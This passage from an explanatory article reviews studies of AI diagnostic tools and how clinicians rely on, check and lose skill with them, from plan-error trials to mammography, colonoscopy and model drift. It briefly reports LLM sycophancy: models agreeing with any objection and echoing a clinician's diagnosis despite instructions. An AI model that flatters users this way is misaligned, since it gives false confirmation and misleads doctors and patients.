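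The team used LLMs and then physician review to compile 4,249 actions that a doctor might plausibly take in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant a good plan should include the action, and 3 or less meant it should not. An error counted as potentially severe only if all three physicians rated it that way.

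Across 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical sources, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so following the worst system's plan would have reduced that share by only a third.

To compare whole plans, Wu and colleagues weighted each action by the harm at stake: 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. Precision is the weighted share of a plan's recommendations that the experts approved, and recall is the weighted share of the necessary actions that the plan included. The overall score combines them:

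$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a patient needs one action whose omission could cause severe harm, two with moderate stakes and four with mild stakes. Their weights add up to 44. A plan that omits only the severe item covers six of the seven actions, but its recall is 20/44, or 45%. A plan that omits all four mild items has a recall of 91%. Neither plan contains a wrong recommendation, so both have perfect precision, and their overall scores are 0.63 and 0.95.

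These rates measure what could happen if a doctor followed the plan exactly. The software that graded the plans often counted an action as missing when the plan implied it but didn't state it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might well arrange without being told. So the rates probably overstate the danger to patients whose doctors use AI as one source among several. They may be more realistic for patients whose doctors treat the answer as a complete specialist opinion.

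An omission is harder to notice than a false statement because checking the text doesn't reveal it. Suppose a doctor asks an AI about a 68-year-old man with iron-deficiency anaemia. The AI recommends iron tablets, a repeat blood count and a review of his medicines, but not an examination of the bowel, where a cancer may be bleeding. The doctor could check every line against a guideline and find nothing wrong. To notice the gap, she would need to know already what the case requires, and she may have consulted the AI because she wasn't sure.

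A false statement can also contradict something the doctor already knows, such as the patient's age or the usual dose of a drug, but missing advice rarely does. As Wu and colleagues point out, an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks just like a complete one.

### Physicians and AI on the same cases

Wu and colleagues then gave the cases to 101 generalist physicians from practices across the United States. Each wrote plans for six cases. For two they could use ordinary references but no AI, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use whatever they liked. The researchers varied the order and scored the 606 plans the same way as the AI systems' plans.

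Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that didn't. This comparison is sound because the researchers randomly assigned conditions to cases. The gap was wider between plans made with AI and plans made without it, but that comparison is weaker because physicians chose when to use AI, and those who did may have been more thorough anyway.

The gains were modest, though, and physicians with AI still scored below the leading LLMs working alone. It seems that 29 of the 101 never sent GPT-5.4 a message. Those who did exchanged an average of 1.8 messages per case, and longer conversations were not associated with better plans. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the physician then left out. If the physicians had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4.

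That last result is less impressive than it sounds because most errors on this test are omissions, so merging two lists will usually raise the score unless one contains many harmful suggestions. Physicians who typed short plans also lost points for leaving out routine steps they would have taken in their own clinics. The researchers gave the LLMs nearly the same instructions as the physicians, but an LLM can easily write out every step. Some of the gap between physicians and LLMs may therefore reflect how much each wrote. Still, physicians with AI left out actions that were on their screens, which is the opposite of what happened in Pakistan.

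### Correct advice that clinicians reject

Both kinds of mistake occurred in a study of autism diagnosis. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested ADIS, software that reads clinical notes, underlines sentences describing autism-related behaviour and suggests a diagnosis by counting how many official criteria the notes meet. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each reviewed four real cases, using the software for two of them. They made the right decision 62.5% of the time when ADIS was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

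These percentages come from 32 and ten decisions respectively, so one more correct answer would have raised the 40% to 50%. Harder cases may also explain part of the gap. ADIS was wrong about only two children, and clinicians without the software were right about one of them, "River", only half the time.

The results look quite different when split by training:

| | Trainees | Clinicians who had completed training |
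|---|---|---|
| Made the wrong decision when ADIS was wrong | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| Made the wrong decision when ADIS was right | 5 of 16 (31%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The trainees followed every wrong suggestion. The trained clinicians went against most of the wrong suggestions, but also against almost half of the right ones. The difference between the two patterns was statistically significant, though it depends heavily on four decisions by trainees. Both groups were about as confident when ADIS was wrong as when it was right, even though they could see which sentences it had relied on.

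Overall, clinicians were right in 57% of the cases with ADIS and 67% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The scoring may also have been too harsh. Clinicians decided whether to refer a child for an autism evaluation, but their decisions were scored against whether the child had autism. Referring a child who turns out not to have autism can be good practice.

Studies of LLMs have found similar signs of under-reliance. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well alone. A later trial on patient care tasks found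 a modest improvement.

One explanation is that the doctors in the earlier trial didn't know how to question an LLM effectively. But the physicians in Wu's trial had two more years to get used to the technology, and many still didn't use good suggestions, so inexperience probably isn't the only reason. The scores don't show whether a doctor left out a correct suggestion because she disagreed with it, hadn't read that far or didn't want a longer plan.

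Whether clinicians benefit also depends on what they already know. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from LLMs improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians but not that of specialists. Biased output greatly reduced the benefit. The specialists may have ignored good advice or needed it less.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* tested 185 medical students before and after they used AI. Accuracy improved for 65 and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so a student's rating of the AI's influence did not indicate whether it had helped. Most of the benefit went to students who had done poorly beforehand, but they are also the least able to recognise a bad suggestion.

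### Results from clinics

How much wrong advice matters in practice depends on how often it occurs. Let g be the gain in a doctor's accuracy when the advice is right, l the loss when it is wrong, and e the share of advice that is wrong. On average, the advice improves accuracy if

$$e < \frac{g}{g + l}$$

In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors chose the right diagnosis about 90% of the time with sound advice and, by the earlier estimate, 62% of the time with wrong advice. If they would have been right 75% of the time alone, the tool would improve their accuracy as long as less than about half of its advice was wrong. At 85% alone, the limit would be about one-fifth. The trial had no unaided group, so it can't show which limit is closer to the truth. This calculation also counts all mistakes equally, although one missed heart attack can outweigh several better diagnoses of a rash.

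Most studies report that clinicians do better with AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies, and 76 of the 87 that compared people with and without AI found a benefit. But these results mostly concern short-term performance on a set task, and few of the studies followed what happened to patients.

The MASAI trial in Sweden is an exception. It randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or the usual practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, 2026). An earlier analysis found that AI support reduced reading work by 44% and increased cancer detection by 29%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). If the reduction in work came entirely from replacing two readers with one, nearly nine in ten mammograms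 in the AI group had only one reader.

Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients, because screening also detects some that would never have caused illness. The 2026 analysis therefore counted interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening round. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse.

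The ecancer press article *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* went further and credited AI with a 12% reduction in later cancer diagnoses. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap of at least 11 roughly 40% of the time. The trial is good evidence that the programme could save radiologists a lot of time without missing more cancers, but weak evidence that it prevented any cancers.

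The clinical reference service epocrates reports that specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI helped detect more cancers without raising more false alarms. Sensitivity was 73.8% with standard reading and significantly higher with AI. But sensitivity rises whenever screening detects more cancers, including harmless ones, so the interval cancer rate is the more cautious measure.

An LLM has also shown some benefit in ordinary clinics. AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health developed with OpenAI for its primary care clinics in Nairobi, reviews what clinicians enter in the record and alerts them to possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians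 who had it. The tool also prompts clinicians to complete their notes, so some of the apparent improvement could be better record-keeping.

Clinicians in both programmes used AI differently from those in the vignette experiments. AI Consult responds to decisions that the clinician has already started to record, whereas Qazi's doctors could read a proposed diagnosis before forming their own. In MASAI, experienced radiologists used software that did one well-defined task. Both tools also made errors at their natural rate, but in the experiments researchers had made 30% to 50% of the advice wrong.

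Real care also offers more chances to correct a mistake. A clinician in Nairobi can ask the patient another question, and a woman with a suspicious mammogram has more tests before anyone treats her for cancer. A doctor working from a written case has nothing more to examine. MASAI also followed the women long enough to find cancers that both the software and the radiologists had missed, while doctors in ordinary practice often don't learn how their cases ended.

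But neither study shows that clinicians reliably catch errors. In MASAI, radiologists could have missed most of the cancers that the software missed, and the programme could still have matched standard reading because the software found others. To measure how often radiologists catch errors, researchers would need to record each radiologist's reading before and after they see the software's output, then compare both readings with the later diagnosis.

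### Would AI do better alone?

If clinicians accept wrong advice and discard good advice, removing them from some decisions might improve care. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a viewpoint published in *JAMA* in August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue that it soon will. They limit the claim to five mental tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They argue that AI already matches or beats doctors at these tasks, and that the gap will widen as models improve and doctors who rely on them lose skill.

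Their most important evidence comes from two reviews of people working with AI, both described in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). One pooled 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Adding AI improved results where people had outperformed it, but adding a person made results worse where the AI had been better. The other review covered 52 clinical studies and found that doctors with AI outperformed neither AI alone nor the better of doctor and AI working separately.

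The viewpoint also cites comparisons between AI and doctors. In one, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, against 15.9% for 20 internists who reviewed 302 of them. In another, which used 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Few doctors would handle a difficult case that way, so the second result is weak evidence of how AI would compare with normal care.

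Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations and that some recent studies found doctors equal or superior to AI. Epocrates quotes them as saying their conclusion is "unsettling but seems probable". Two of the four authors have a financial stake in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI healthcare company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

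The physician trial by Wu and colleagues partly supports the viewpoint, because doctors with AI scored below the leading LLMs. But the doctors contributed appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed, and the combined plans would have done best. Adding a doctor therefore doesn't have to make the result worse. In this trial, the doctors lost points mainly by leaving out what the AI had suggested, which a better way of working might fix.

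Wu and colleagues also found that a second AI could catch some errors. Plans scored 2.6 points higher when a model from another company reviewed them than when the first model reviewed its own work, though the result depended mostly on how good the final reviewer was. This supports the case for care without a doctor, because it suggests that the checker need not be human, but it also shows that a single model working alone still makes errors that need catching.

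Leroy and colleagues chose the cases in the autism study partly by whether ADIS got them right, so its accuracy there doesn't show how it would perform alone in a clinic. ADIS was right in 32 of the 42 decisions where clinicians used it (76%), and the clinicians were right in only 57%, which would otherwise seem to support the viewpoint even more strongly.

Written cases also remove one of the doctor's main advantages, because a doctor reading the same text as the AI can't notice that a patient looks grey or learn that she stopped taking warfarin last month. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can outperform people using the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, but points out that such tasks don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. This matters more for a doctor at the bedside of a confused patient, who may know a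 great deal that the AI doesn't, than for one answering a written question about a laboratory result, who may know nothing more.

The AMA rejected the viewpoint's conclusion. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. He also questioned whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. The same week, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework of physicians' responsibilities. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* lists five: keeping patients' trust, exercising clinical judgement, shaping how care uses technology, making sure AI is safe and fair, and preparing future physicians.

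Whyte's question about chest pain concerns what patients would prefer. Their preference is a reason to offer them a doctor, but it isn't evidence that the doctor would diagnose them more accurately. His point about the practice of medicine is fair, but it doesn't address a claim about five specific tasks. The framework's reliance on clinical judgement is also hard to reconcile with the trials, in which doctors often rejected good advice or accepted bad advice. The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in the outcome too.

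The AMA could make a stronger argument from the missing evidence on patient outcomes. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji, a hospital physician who also worked on NOHARM, urges caution based on medicine's long experience with quality improvement. He refers to a traditional scheme that judges care by its structure, its processes and its outcomes for patients. Almost all the comparisons that favour AI working alone score the process, such as whether a plan lists the right tests. The right test helps a patient only if someone orders it, the patient attends and a clinician acts on the result.

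To settle the dispute, researchers would have to assign similar patients to doctors alone, doctors with AI, or AI alone with an emergency backstop, and compare their outcomes. The MASAI mammography trial comes closest in size and follow-up, but it had no AI-only group.

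## How should a clinician check a single output?

Telling clinicians to be careful with AI probably won't achieve much. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that methods aimed only at reducing cognitive bias have had inconsistent results in diagnosis, and that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as bias does. A doctor who doesn't know a fact won't find it by reading the output more slowly. She has to look at something else, such as the original scan, the record or the patient. The ways in which AI outputs go wrong suggest seven steps:

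1. Form a provisional view before reading the output.
2. Confirm that the tool received the right, complete and usable data.
3. Confirm that the patient and the question fall within the tool's intended use.
4. Trace each decisive claim to the record or a source.
5. Ask what the output leaves out.
6. Look for evidence that doesn't come from the same model.
7. Record the reasoning.

No trial has tested the seven steps together. Some take only seconds, and a failure at one step can make the later ones unnecessary. For example, if the tool analyzed the wrong patient's scan, the clinician does not need to check its claims.

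### Forming a view first

A doctor who forms a provisional view before reading the tool's output can learn from whether the two agree. Suppose a tool is right in 96% of cases, a doctor working alone is right in 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the tool is wrong about one time in five. When they agree, it is wrong less than one time in 100. A doctor who reads the output first loses much of this information, because the output may have shaped her view. In practice, an unusual case can mislead both of them, so agreement is less reassuring than these figures suggest.

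Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, which draws on interviews about AI in healthcare, describes a workflow in which the software withholds its result until the clinician has recorded an initial opinion. The clinician then records whether she changed it. However, clinicians who see the AI's result late may be more likely to reject it when it is right.

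In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders. They gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group read the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary references, then gave the AI the case and their answers and decided whether to change anything. In both groups, the software could also show where the physician and the AI disagreed.

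The physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who saw it after answering on their own scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw it. The difference between the groups' final scores could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. However, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference.

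This doesn't show that reading the output first is safer. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians who relied on it more would tend to score higher. Relying more on a tool that was wrong more often than the physicians would lower their scores. Even in this trial, physicians in the group that answered first sometimes did worse after seeing the AI's analysis. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

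Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, made a similar comparison with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to make a provisional decision first found the AI's advice less useful. This fits the concern about late advice, but advice can also be less useful because the reader has already found the problem.

A clinician who commits to a first reading may still defer to the AI later. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had drawn attention to something they had missed, and sometimes because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. A sensible rule for a radiologist is to change a reading only if she can point to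 what she now sees on the image.

The argument for forming a view before seeing the software's output therefore depends more on reasoning than on trial results. It is strongest when the doctor knows enough to have a useful opinion and a mistake would be serious. It can't apply to software that marks polyps on live video during a colonoscopy, because the marks appear as the doctor sees each image.

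### The input and the intended use

Before comparing an output with a scan, the doctor should look at the image the tool received and check the patient's name, the date, the side of the body and the image quality. Otherwise, an accurate description of the wrong patient's scan will falsely reassure her. If the software doesn't display the image it sent, asking the model whether one arrived is a weak check, because models can describe images they never received.

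When the input is text, the doctor can compare it with what she knows about the patient. An LLM that received last month's medication list but not today's blood results may give an answer that is reasonable for that input but out of date.

The tool's accuracy figures apply only to patients and questions like those in its validation study. IDx-DR screens for diabetic retinopathy, so a negative result is not evidence against glaucoma. The patient's age, the scanner or the patient's position during the scan can also fall outside the intended use. The output may still be right, but the doctor no longer knows how often outputs like it are wrong. Doctors rarely have a relevant error rate for a general-purpose LLM, so the later steps matter more.

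### What the output claims and what it leaves out

Only a few claims in a long summary would change what the doctor does if they were false. She can trace those claims to a source or to the original entry in the record, rather than to a later note that may only be a copy.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI stated that a patient had a fever. The patient had felt feverish, but the recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold of 100.4°F (38°C). One physician noticed and objected, and the model immediately agreed. The recorded temperature settled the question. The model's agreement could not confirm the objection, because LLMs tend to agree with their users and might have accepted a mistaken objection just as readily.

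Tracing claims can't reveal omissions, so the doctor needs a separate list to compare with the output. She can start with her provisional view and add items from a guideline or a list of dangerous causes of the symptom. She can then check whether the output gives a reason for leaving out each missing item. If a tool has raised no alert, she can check whether it was designed to detect each item on the list at all. AHRQ warns that a plausible AI diagnosis can make clinicians less likely to consider uncommon alternatives, which is another reason to write the list before reading the output.

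### Evidence from outside the model

A clinician can best check an output against a source independent of the model, such as a repeat blood test, an earlier scan, the patient's own account or a colleague who hasn't seen the output. Running the same model again is unlikely to reveal an error it makes consistently, and different models share many mistakes. Breast screening programmes already use independent checks, with two people reading each mammogram separately and a set process for resolving disagreements.

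A doctor who wants a second opinion from an LLM should keep her own opinion out of the request. In 58 of their cases, Everett and colleagues checked whether the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses. It did in 3% of cases when the AI went first, and in 48% when the clinician went first and pasted in her answers, even though the researchers had told the model to ignore them. The AI could therefore seem to confirm a doctor's diagnosis independently when it had already read that diagnosis in her request.

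The record should show the doctor's initial view, the AI's output, the final decision and the reason for any change. Without the initial view, nobody can later tell whether the output changed her mind, and having it on record may also affect how a jury judges her. People interviewed by Health Education England thought that having to justify a decision would make clinicians consider the output more carefully, although its report cites no trial showing this. They also wanted software to do most of the recording, since a form that takes longer than the check would discourage clinicians from both checking and recording.

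### How hard to check

Nobody can apply all seven steps fully to every output. A check is worth doing if its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

$$p \times c \times H > K$$

Here p is the chance that the output contains an error, c is the chance that the check finds it, H is the harm avoided by finding it, and K is the burden of the check, including whatever else the doctor could have done with the time. H and K must use the same units.

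Suppose p is 4%, c is 70%, H is 100 and K is 1. The expected benefit is 0.04 × 0.70 × 100 = 2.8, almost three times K, so the check is worth doing. If the output is instead a suggested heading for a clinic letter, and a bad heading would do harm of only 1, the expected benefit falls to 0.028. Even if the heading were certainly wrong, the benefit would be 0.7, which is still less than K, so the check would not be worth doing.

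The rule also helps a doctor decide when to stop checking. If the first check finds nothing, the chance of an error falls from 4% to about 1.2%. A second check with the same cost and the same chance of finding a remaining error would have an expected benefit of 0.86, less than its cost. A cheaper or more sensitive check might still be worthwhile.

The formula omits the harm done when checking leads a doctor to reject a correct output. Suppose this happens with 2% of correct outputs, and each mistaken rejection also causes a harm of 100. That adds an expected harm of 1.92, which reduces the net benefit of the first check from 2.8 to 0.88. A check that makes doctors suspicious without giving them much information can therefore do more harm than good.

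At the bedside, p is the hardest number to know, because a published error rate is an average over other patients and the rate for this patient may be much higher or lower. In the earlier screening example, most flags were wrong and almost all unflagged results were right, so a single overall error rate would be misleading for both groups.

A doctor's personal experience with a tool is also weak evidence that it is safe. If the tool is wrong 4% of the time, she has a 44% chance of seeing no errors in her first 20 cases. Even if it is wrong 14% of the time, she has about a 5% chance of seeing none. After 20 correct results, she may well conclude that the tool is safe and stop looking for errors. AHRQ describes a similar effect in automation research, where people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails.

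It is often easier to start by calculating the error rate above which a check is worthwhile. With c at 70%, H at 100 and K at 1, that means p above about 1.4%. The doctor then needs to judge only whether the error rate could plausibly be that high, rather than estimate it exactly. If the possible harm were ten times greater, the threshold would be 0.14%, and few diagnostic tools have evidence of an error rate that low for a particular type of patient.

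### An invented case

In an invented case, a 67-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a cough and a fever. An image tool flags a possible nodule in his upper right lung. An LLM's summary of his record includes the sentence "CT last year: no lung nodules." If the doctor believes the summary, she may dismiss the flag as a false alarm.

She examined the man and his chest X-ray before opening either output. She saw a patch at the bottom of the left lung and wrote "probable pneumonia". She didn't notice anything in the upper right lung.

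The name and date on the X-ray are correct, but a technician took it with a portable machine while the man was lying down. The tool's instructions cover only standing X-rays, so its published accuracy doesn't apply. The flag is weaker evidence than usual, though she can't ignore it.

The statement about the CT is decisive, so she opens the report. The scan was of the abdomen and included only the lowest part of the lungs, and the radiologist reported no nodules there. The LLM had extended this finding to the whole of both lungs. The two outputs no longer conflict, because the CT never showed the area the image tool marked.

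She then looks for what each output left out. The summary omits the man's 40 years of smoking and a nurse's entry that he has lost 6 kg since spring. The image tool detects only nodules, so an unmarked left lung is no evidence against pneumonia.

Asking the LLM whether it is sure about the CT would add little. Instead, the doctor finds a chest X-ray from three years ago, which shows nothing in the marked area. She asks a radiologist to read today's X-ray without mentioning the flag, and the radiologist sees a faint shadow in the same place. The doctor treats the pneumonia and orders a chest CT. She records her first reading, both outputs, the mistake in the summary and her reason for ordering the scan.

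Opening the CT report took a minute, and a missed lung cancer could have killed the man, so that check was clearly worth making. The clinician didn't check the summary's claim that his appendix was removed in 1985, because none of her decisions depended on it. Ordering the new CT was reasonable whether it shows a cancer or only a harmless scar.

### Ratings that show where to look

A tool could help by indicating which outputs most need checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026, tested this on 72 physicians with training in AI. Each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The treatment group saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical accuracy rating with a red,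 orange or green light for each recommendation. The control group saw the same recommendations without the reminder or ratings.

The physicians with the reminder and ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all the improvement came from the three cases with errors, the difference on those cases was about 15 points. For comparison, wrong advice had lowered scores by 14 points in the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues, though the two trials used different models and doctors.

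The registry entry for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* explains how the colour of each light was set. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the three ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange otherwise. If the usual accuracy were 85%, for example, ratings of 95%, 90% and 40% would average 75% and turn the light red.

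The result is encouraging, but the trial doesn't show how much of it came from the reminder and how much from the lights. The test was also probably easier than real use, because researchers had inserted the errors and the three models were rating mistakes they might not have made themselves. When an LLM makes the mistake itself, other models may share it and rate it highly, and one of the three raters was the model that had supplied the advice. Stated confidence is also a poor guide on the hardest questions.

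The share of wrong recommendations also affects how often a red light is correct. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights are correct. If 4% are wrong, 25% of red lights are correct, and doctors may start to ignore them.

Such a light could still be useful. At a 4% error rate, it would turn red for about 13% of recommendations. Of those, 25% would be wrong, compared with 0.9% of the rest. With the earlier costs, a full check would be worthwhile only after a red light. That would save a lot of time, but one error in five would appear without a red light, so clinicians would still need to check any output that could lead to serious harm, whatever the colour.

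### Time pressure and loss of skill

Checks are most likely to lapse when a department is busy. AHRQ notes that people over-rely on automation more when they are short of time or have a heavy workload, and hospitals often introduce AI to relieve those pressures. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that users defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify.

Both problems raise K in the formula. If other patients are waiting and K rises from 1 to 3, an expected benefit of 2.8 no longer justifies the check. The doctor may be right to skip it, but the output is just as likely to be wrong as on a quiet day. A hospital that relies on clinicians' checks therefore has to allow time for them. It can also make them easier, for instance by displaying the original laboratory result beside each claim or opening the previous scan automatically.

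Long-term use of AI could also lower c if clinicians lose the skill to recognise errors. With the original figures, a doctor who finds only 20% of errors instead of 70% gets an expected benefit of 0.8 from a check that costs 1. Checking would then no longer be worth her time, even though the tool would be no safer.

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In about three months afterwards, when the software was active only on some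 days, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Other changes could explain some or all of this. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Busier doctors may have spent less time inspecting each bowel, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on inspection time. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, though not for every difference between the two groups.

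The results of colonoscopies with AI are also hard to explain by a simple loss of skill. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but it suggests that something else may have reduced detection on all days. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill after an average of 27 years' experience. If AI did cause the fall, doctors may simply have paid less attention on days without it.

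A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
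| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After the AI was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting level. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That range is compatible with a moderate decline, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The evidence for the less experienced doctors is weaker, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, also describes a reassuring result.

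The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right, because the studies measured different things. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size and found no change in the number of advanced adenomas, the type most likely to become cancer. The Norwegian study left out polyps smaller than 5 mm. AI might therefore make doctors less likely to notice small growths without affecting how well they notice larger ones. The Norwegian doctors also lost access to AI altogether, while the Polish doctors had it on some days and not on others.

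That last difference matters to hospitals that hope to preserve skills by scheduling sessions without AI. The Polish doctors were already doing nearly half their colonoscopies without it, and their detection rate in those procedures still fell. These hospitals would need to measure how well their clinicians do in the sessions without AI.

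## Why must a tool be checked again after it enters use?

A diagnostic tool can become less accurate even if its software stays the same. Its developer fitted it to records of patients from particular hospitals and years, and it keeps applying the patterns in those records after the patients, equipment or treatments have changed. This difference between the data used to build a model and the data it now receives is called dataset shift. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), a consultation on how to measure AI devices in real use, calls it drift and lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and infrastructure among its causes. It also notes that developers mostly test their devices on past records or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how a device will perform once conditions change.

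### How accuracy changes unnoticed

A model estimates P(Y | X), the probability of disease Y given the inputs X. After the model enters use, the mix of inputs can change, the disease can become more or less common, or the probability of disease given the same inputs can change.

A change in the inputs affects many patients at once, unlike a typing error in one record. Suppose a laboratory switches from reporting creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre. A normal result of 1.0 becomes 88, and a risk score built for the old unit will rate everyone as having kidney failure. Staff would probably notice that within a day. They are less likely to notice if a new scanner produces slightly smoother images and the tool misses a few more small nodules as a result. New kinds of patient can have a similar effect. If a hospital opens a cancer centre,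 its chest X-ray tool will receive many more images of lungs scarred by treatment, which may have been rare in its training data.

The chance that a flag is correct also depends on how common the disease is, as the earlier comparison of screening with a specialist clinic showed, and this can change with the seasons within a single clinic. If influenza is common among patients with a cough in January and rare in May, a doctor who learned in winter to act on every flag could be acting mostly on false alarms by May.

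A new treatment can make a tool inaccurate even when its input data look the same as before. Suppose a score predicts death from pneumonia, and a new drug then halves the death rate. Patients still arrive with the same ages, temperatures and blood results, but the score now overstates their risk by a factor of two.

Some of these changes have already affected tools in use. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* describes an analysis of a sepsis algorithm by the news outlet STAT. The algorithm's predictive value had dropped significantly over time because the hospital's patients changed during the COVID-19 pandemic.

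A tool's measured accuracy can also change because clinicians act on its predictions. Suppose that 120 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without treatment, and a tool flags 200 patients, including 100 of the 120. Its sensitivity is 83%, and half its flags are correct (a positive predictive value of 50%). Doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent 40 of the 100 deteriorations. Because that treatment worked, the records show only 60 deteriorations among the flagged patients and 20 among the rest, so the tool's sensitivity appears to fall to 75% and its positive predictive value to 30%. If the vendor retrained the tool on these records, the new version would underestimate the risk to such patients.

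### The Epic sepsis model

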